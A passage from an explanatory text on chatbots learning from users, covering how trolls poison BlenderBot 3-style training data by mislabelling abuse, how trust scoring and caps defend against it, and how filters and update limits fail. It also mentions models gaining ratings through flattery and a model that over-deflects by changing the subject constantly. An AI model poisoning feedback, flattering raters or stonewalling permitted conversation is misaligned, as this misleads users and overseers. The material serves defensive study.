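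5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The researchers tested this on real messages with simulated users. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. In the standard test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The table shows how often the final classifier mislabeled new messages.

| Method | All users honest | Half are standard trolls | Half submit only abuse, labelled safe |
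|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all the troll data, using an answer key | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Checking both users and messages removes most of the damage from standard trolls, but it also discards a lot of good data. In a test against these trolls, 46% of the messages it removed were sound.

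A gentler version doesn't exclude anyone outright. It gives each message a score:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Trust is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose. Suppose two people label the same ambiguous joke safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 45%. The first person's other labels have an average probability of 90%, and the second person's average 20%. Setting α to 0.5 weights the joke's probability and the person's average equally, which gives scores of 0.675 and 0.325. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore keeps the first person's label for the joke and drops the second person's. This version had an error rate of 15% with standard trolls and did no harm when everybody was honest.

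The last column of the table is more worrying, because every method there did worse than no protection. The trolls in that column submit only disguised abuse and label all of it safe, so the data contain no correctly labelled examples of that kind of abuse. Ordinary chat logs resemble this case, because people who type slurs into a chatbot don't label them unsafe, and a developer who treats unlabelled messages as acceptable in effect labels them safe.

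Ju and colleagues also tried the gentler version on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, using an existing safety classifier to estimate trust. This method again identified bad messages better than judging each one alone. But when Xu and colleagues used ratings from BlenderBot 3's users to train a program that judges replies, removing suspicious users raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. One likely reason is that trolls often gave sincere feedback. Raters found that much of the feedback in hostile conversations looked genuine.

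Scoring users has a more basic problem when the goal is to learn norms. The score measures how well someone agrees with a classifier trained mostly on other people's labels, so an honest dissenter can score as badly as a troll. If most players in a game label slurs as harmless banter and one player keeps labelling them as abuse, the method would give her a low score and might delete everything she has contributed. If many of the others privately agree with her, as in Bicchieri's unpopular norms, that deletion would remove the only labels that express their view.

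A simpler precaution is to cap how much any one person can contribute. In the earlier example, two hostile users in a hundred supplied half the messages. A limit of five messages per account reduces their share to 10 of 108, or about 9%. Unlike Ju and colleagues' method, a cap doesn't require anyone to judge who is right. It stops a few prolific users from dominating, but if the two hostile users open ten accounts each, they can again supply about half the messages. A cap also doesn't help when only one person has taught the system about a subject, as with the classmate who taught SimSimi about a schoolgirl, and it restricts devoted helpers as much as trolls. Some people may also deliberately submit misleading feedback to plant a fault that most users would never encounter.

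### What should the developer keep?

Copying users' messages may make a chatbot worse, even when those users are good teachers. Xu and colleagues compared several ways to train a smaller version of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion weights, on the public conversations. An automatic judge rated 83.3% of the original model's replies as good. That share fell to 79.0% when they trained the model to imitate users' messages, but was 84.2% when they trained it to imitate the chatbot's own past replies. Players' lines had been useful training data in LIGHT, but those players were earning stars for staying in character.

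The biggest gains came from sorting the chatbot's replies into good and bad, then training it to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The program described above, which had learned from both users and paid raters, did the sorting, and the share of good replies rose to 90.4%. That figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because the same program also judged the results. The program learned more accurately from paid raters than from users. It reached 88.8% accuracy with about 23,000 judgments from paid raters and 80.7% with 94,000 from users, though paid raters had also labelled the test cases.

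BlenderBot 3's menu recorded whether a reply was rude or just off topic, but replies were then sorted only as good or bad. Training on this mixed feedback made the chatbot more pleasant to talk to but no safer, as the second row below shows. Xu and colleagues then added separate safety training examples, made by taking conversations in which the chatbot had said something unsafe and replacing its reply with a polite change of subject.

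| Training of the small model | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations | Good replies overall |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Good and bad replies | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus one stock reply for unsafe situations | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same, plus varied stock replies and examples of when not to use them | 99.6% | 90.4% |

When the model had only one stock reply, it learned to change the subject all the time, much as NormGym's agents learned to stand still. It also needed to learn when not to use that reply.

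A separate signal for norm violations thus prevents charm from making up for rudeness, the problem in the waiter example. Someone still has to decide what counts as a violation, and here Meta's own classifier both identified the unsafe replies and scored the results. Changing the subject is also a very limited way to follow social norms. If one member of a group chat insults another, someone who changes the subject avoids breaking a rule but does nothing to uphold the rule against insults.

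### What filters remove by mistake

A filter's error rate depends heavily on where the messages come from. BlenderBot 3's original safety filter scored 51 out of 100 on unsafe messages from its own public conversations, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. This test was hard because any unsafe reply in the data had already slipped past the filter. After Xu and colleagues retrained the filter on these conversations, it scored 98. But its score on an older set of deliberately disguised abuse fell from 86 to 79, so retraining a filter on recent abuse can make it worse at recognising older kinds.

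Filters for offensive language wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used offensive-language datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. A word that is an insult in one group can be a greeting in another, and a filter that checks only the word can't distinguish the two uses. It may also flag someone who quotes an insult to complain about it.

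These errors add up when a developer filters whole conversations. One version of the data that Meta released keeps only conversations in which the user never triggered the safety classifier. BlenderBot 3's users sent about 11 messages per conversation. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of most people's harmless messages but 4% of those in a minority dialect. The filter then discards 1 − 0.98¹¹, or 20%, of most people's harmless conversations, and 36% of those in the minority dialect.

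A model trained on the filtered data has fewer chances to learn how the minority speaks and how its members correct one another. Filters can also remove justified anger, because sanctions are often rude. If a filter removes every "How dare you!", the remaining conversations show people who seem not to mind being insulted. The removed reactions are some of the most valuable evidence for a system meant to learn norms from how people react.

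### Can toxic text make a model better?

There is also an argument for leaving some abuse in the training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a 1-billion-weight language model from scratch. They trained each version on the same amount of clean web text, plus a different amount of text from 4chan's /pol/, the board GPT-4chan imitated. They then tried to make each version less toxic.

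Their main technique was steering. A language model represents a concept such as toxicity partly as a direction in its internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each word. Steering shifts that activity away from toxicity while the model writes, without changing the weights. The table shows how toxic each version's text was, from 0 to 100, and how much error each version made in predicting ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

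| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean only | Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| Clean only | Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model and kept almost all of its general ability. Strong steering removed nearly all the toxicity but noticeably damaged the model.

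Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so some directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the overlap is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. Suppose a model was trained on few examples of abuse, and its direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with its direction for political argument. Moving it one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from political argument, which spoils good sentences. If more examples of abuse reduce the overlap to 0.3, the same correction moves it only 0.3 units away from political argument and does much less damage.

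In a toy model with four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers supplied more examples of it. The evidence from real language models is less direct. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately in a version trained with 4chan data than in one trained without it. This is consistent with reduced entanglement but doesn't rule out other explanations.

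Li and colleagues' result doesn't justify letting a chatbot learn from whatever its users type. They chose the share of toxic text, and the benefit shrank when it went above 10%. In live learning, the users determine the share, and a few busy trolls can push it far higher. The steering also needed examples that people had already labelled as toxic.

Li and colleagues trained their models on 4chan data before detoxifying them, whereas a deployed chatbot encounters trolls after its safety training. They cite earlier research which found that further fine-tuning can largely undo safety training, even when nobody intends this. Their result is better evidence for the narrower claim that a model that can recognise abuse is easier to keep from producing it, though recognising abuse doesn't by itself stop the model from producing it. This fits the distinction between knowing a norm and obeying it.

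### How far may an update move the model?

Filtering always lets something through, so developers also limit how much a batch of new data can change the model. They can penalize it for departing from a reference model, as Diplodocus did to stay close to human play. Xu and colleagues used a different method for the full-sized successor to BlenderBot 3. They went back to the same base model and added users' conversations to the original curated, crowdsourced ones instead of replacing them.

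Such limits protect against a single disastrous batch, but small changes can still add up. Suppose a company rejects any update that raises the share of rude replies by more than one percentage point over the current version. Ten updates that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would raise the share by 9 points. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well would expose the drift. But the early version may itself be out of date, and a strict limit also slows the model in adapting to a norm that really has changed.

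Ju and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds of learning, and they point out that errors might compound across rounds. This could happen if the classifier that rates people's trustworthiness is trained on data that the previous classifier selected. A group wrongly rated untrustworthy in the first round would have less influence in the second, and so look even more unusual.

### What should be checked before release?

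Updating in batches gives the developer time to test each new version on conversations that played no part in training. In June 2023, ten months after BlenderBot 3's launch, Meta presented BlenderBot 3x, the published result of BlenderBot 3's live learning. Xu and colleagues trained it in three rounds and had paid raters judge its replies after each one. The share of replies rated good rose from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3 to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% over the three rounds.

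The overall score did not reflect a rise in nonsensical replies in the first round, from 4.6% to 6.0%. The team analysed the errors, found that its sorting program was missing problems such as repeated phrases, and added simple rules to catch them. By the third round, only 2.5% of replies were nonsensical, and inappropriate replies had fallen from 1.3% to 0.4%. If the system had updated itself after every conversation, people would have had no pause between rounds to notice the fault and fix it.

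The raters judged replies only in conversations that Meta considered safe, so the 94.4% doesn't apply to hostile ones. The training also used judgments that paid raters had made in the same way, so the new model could score well by giving such raters whatever they like, including flattery. Members of the public gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's replies, compared with 2.12% for the old one. This is some independent support for the improvement, but thumbs-up ratings also measure what people enjoy.

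When a fault gets past the tests, a developer can roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer must keep the old version ready to run. Rollback also works only if somebody notices the fault, so a chatbot that misleads only a few users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' study, might stay in service for months. It can't undo advice that people have already followed. The logs will also still contain the faulty version's replies and the ratings they earned, so a developer who trains the next version on them without removing the data from that period may bring the fault back.

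Developers still use people's conversations, though often less directly than Meta did. OpenAI used ratings in its GPT-4o update, and in August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. For its work on sycophancy, Anthropic instead trained Claude on artificial conversations patterned on real ones and used a model as the grader.

In that arrangement, users supply the situations but don't decide which responses count as good. A troll can't teach the model that slurs are fine, and a user who wants flattery can't reward the model for it. But a group whose customs differ from the developer's principles can't teach the model those customs either, however clearly its members react when the model breaks them.
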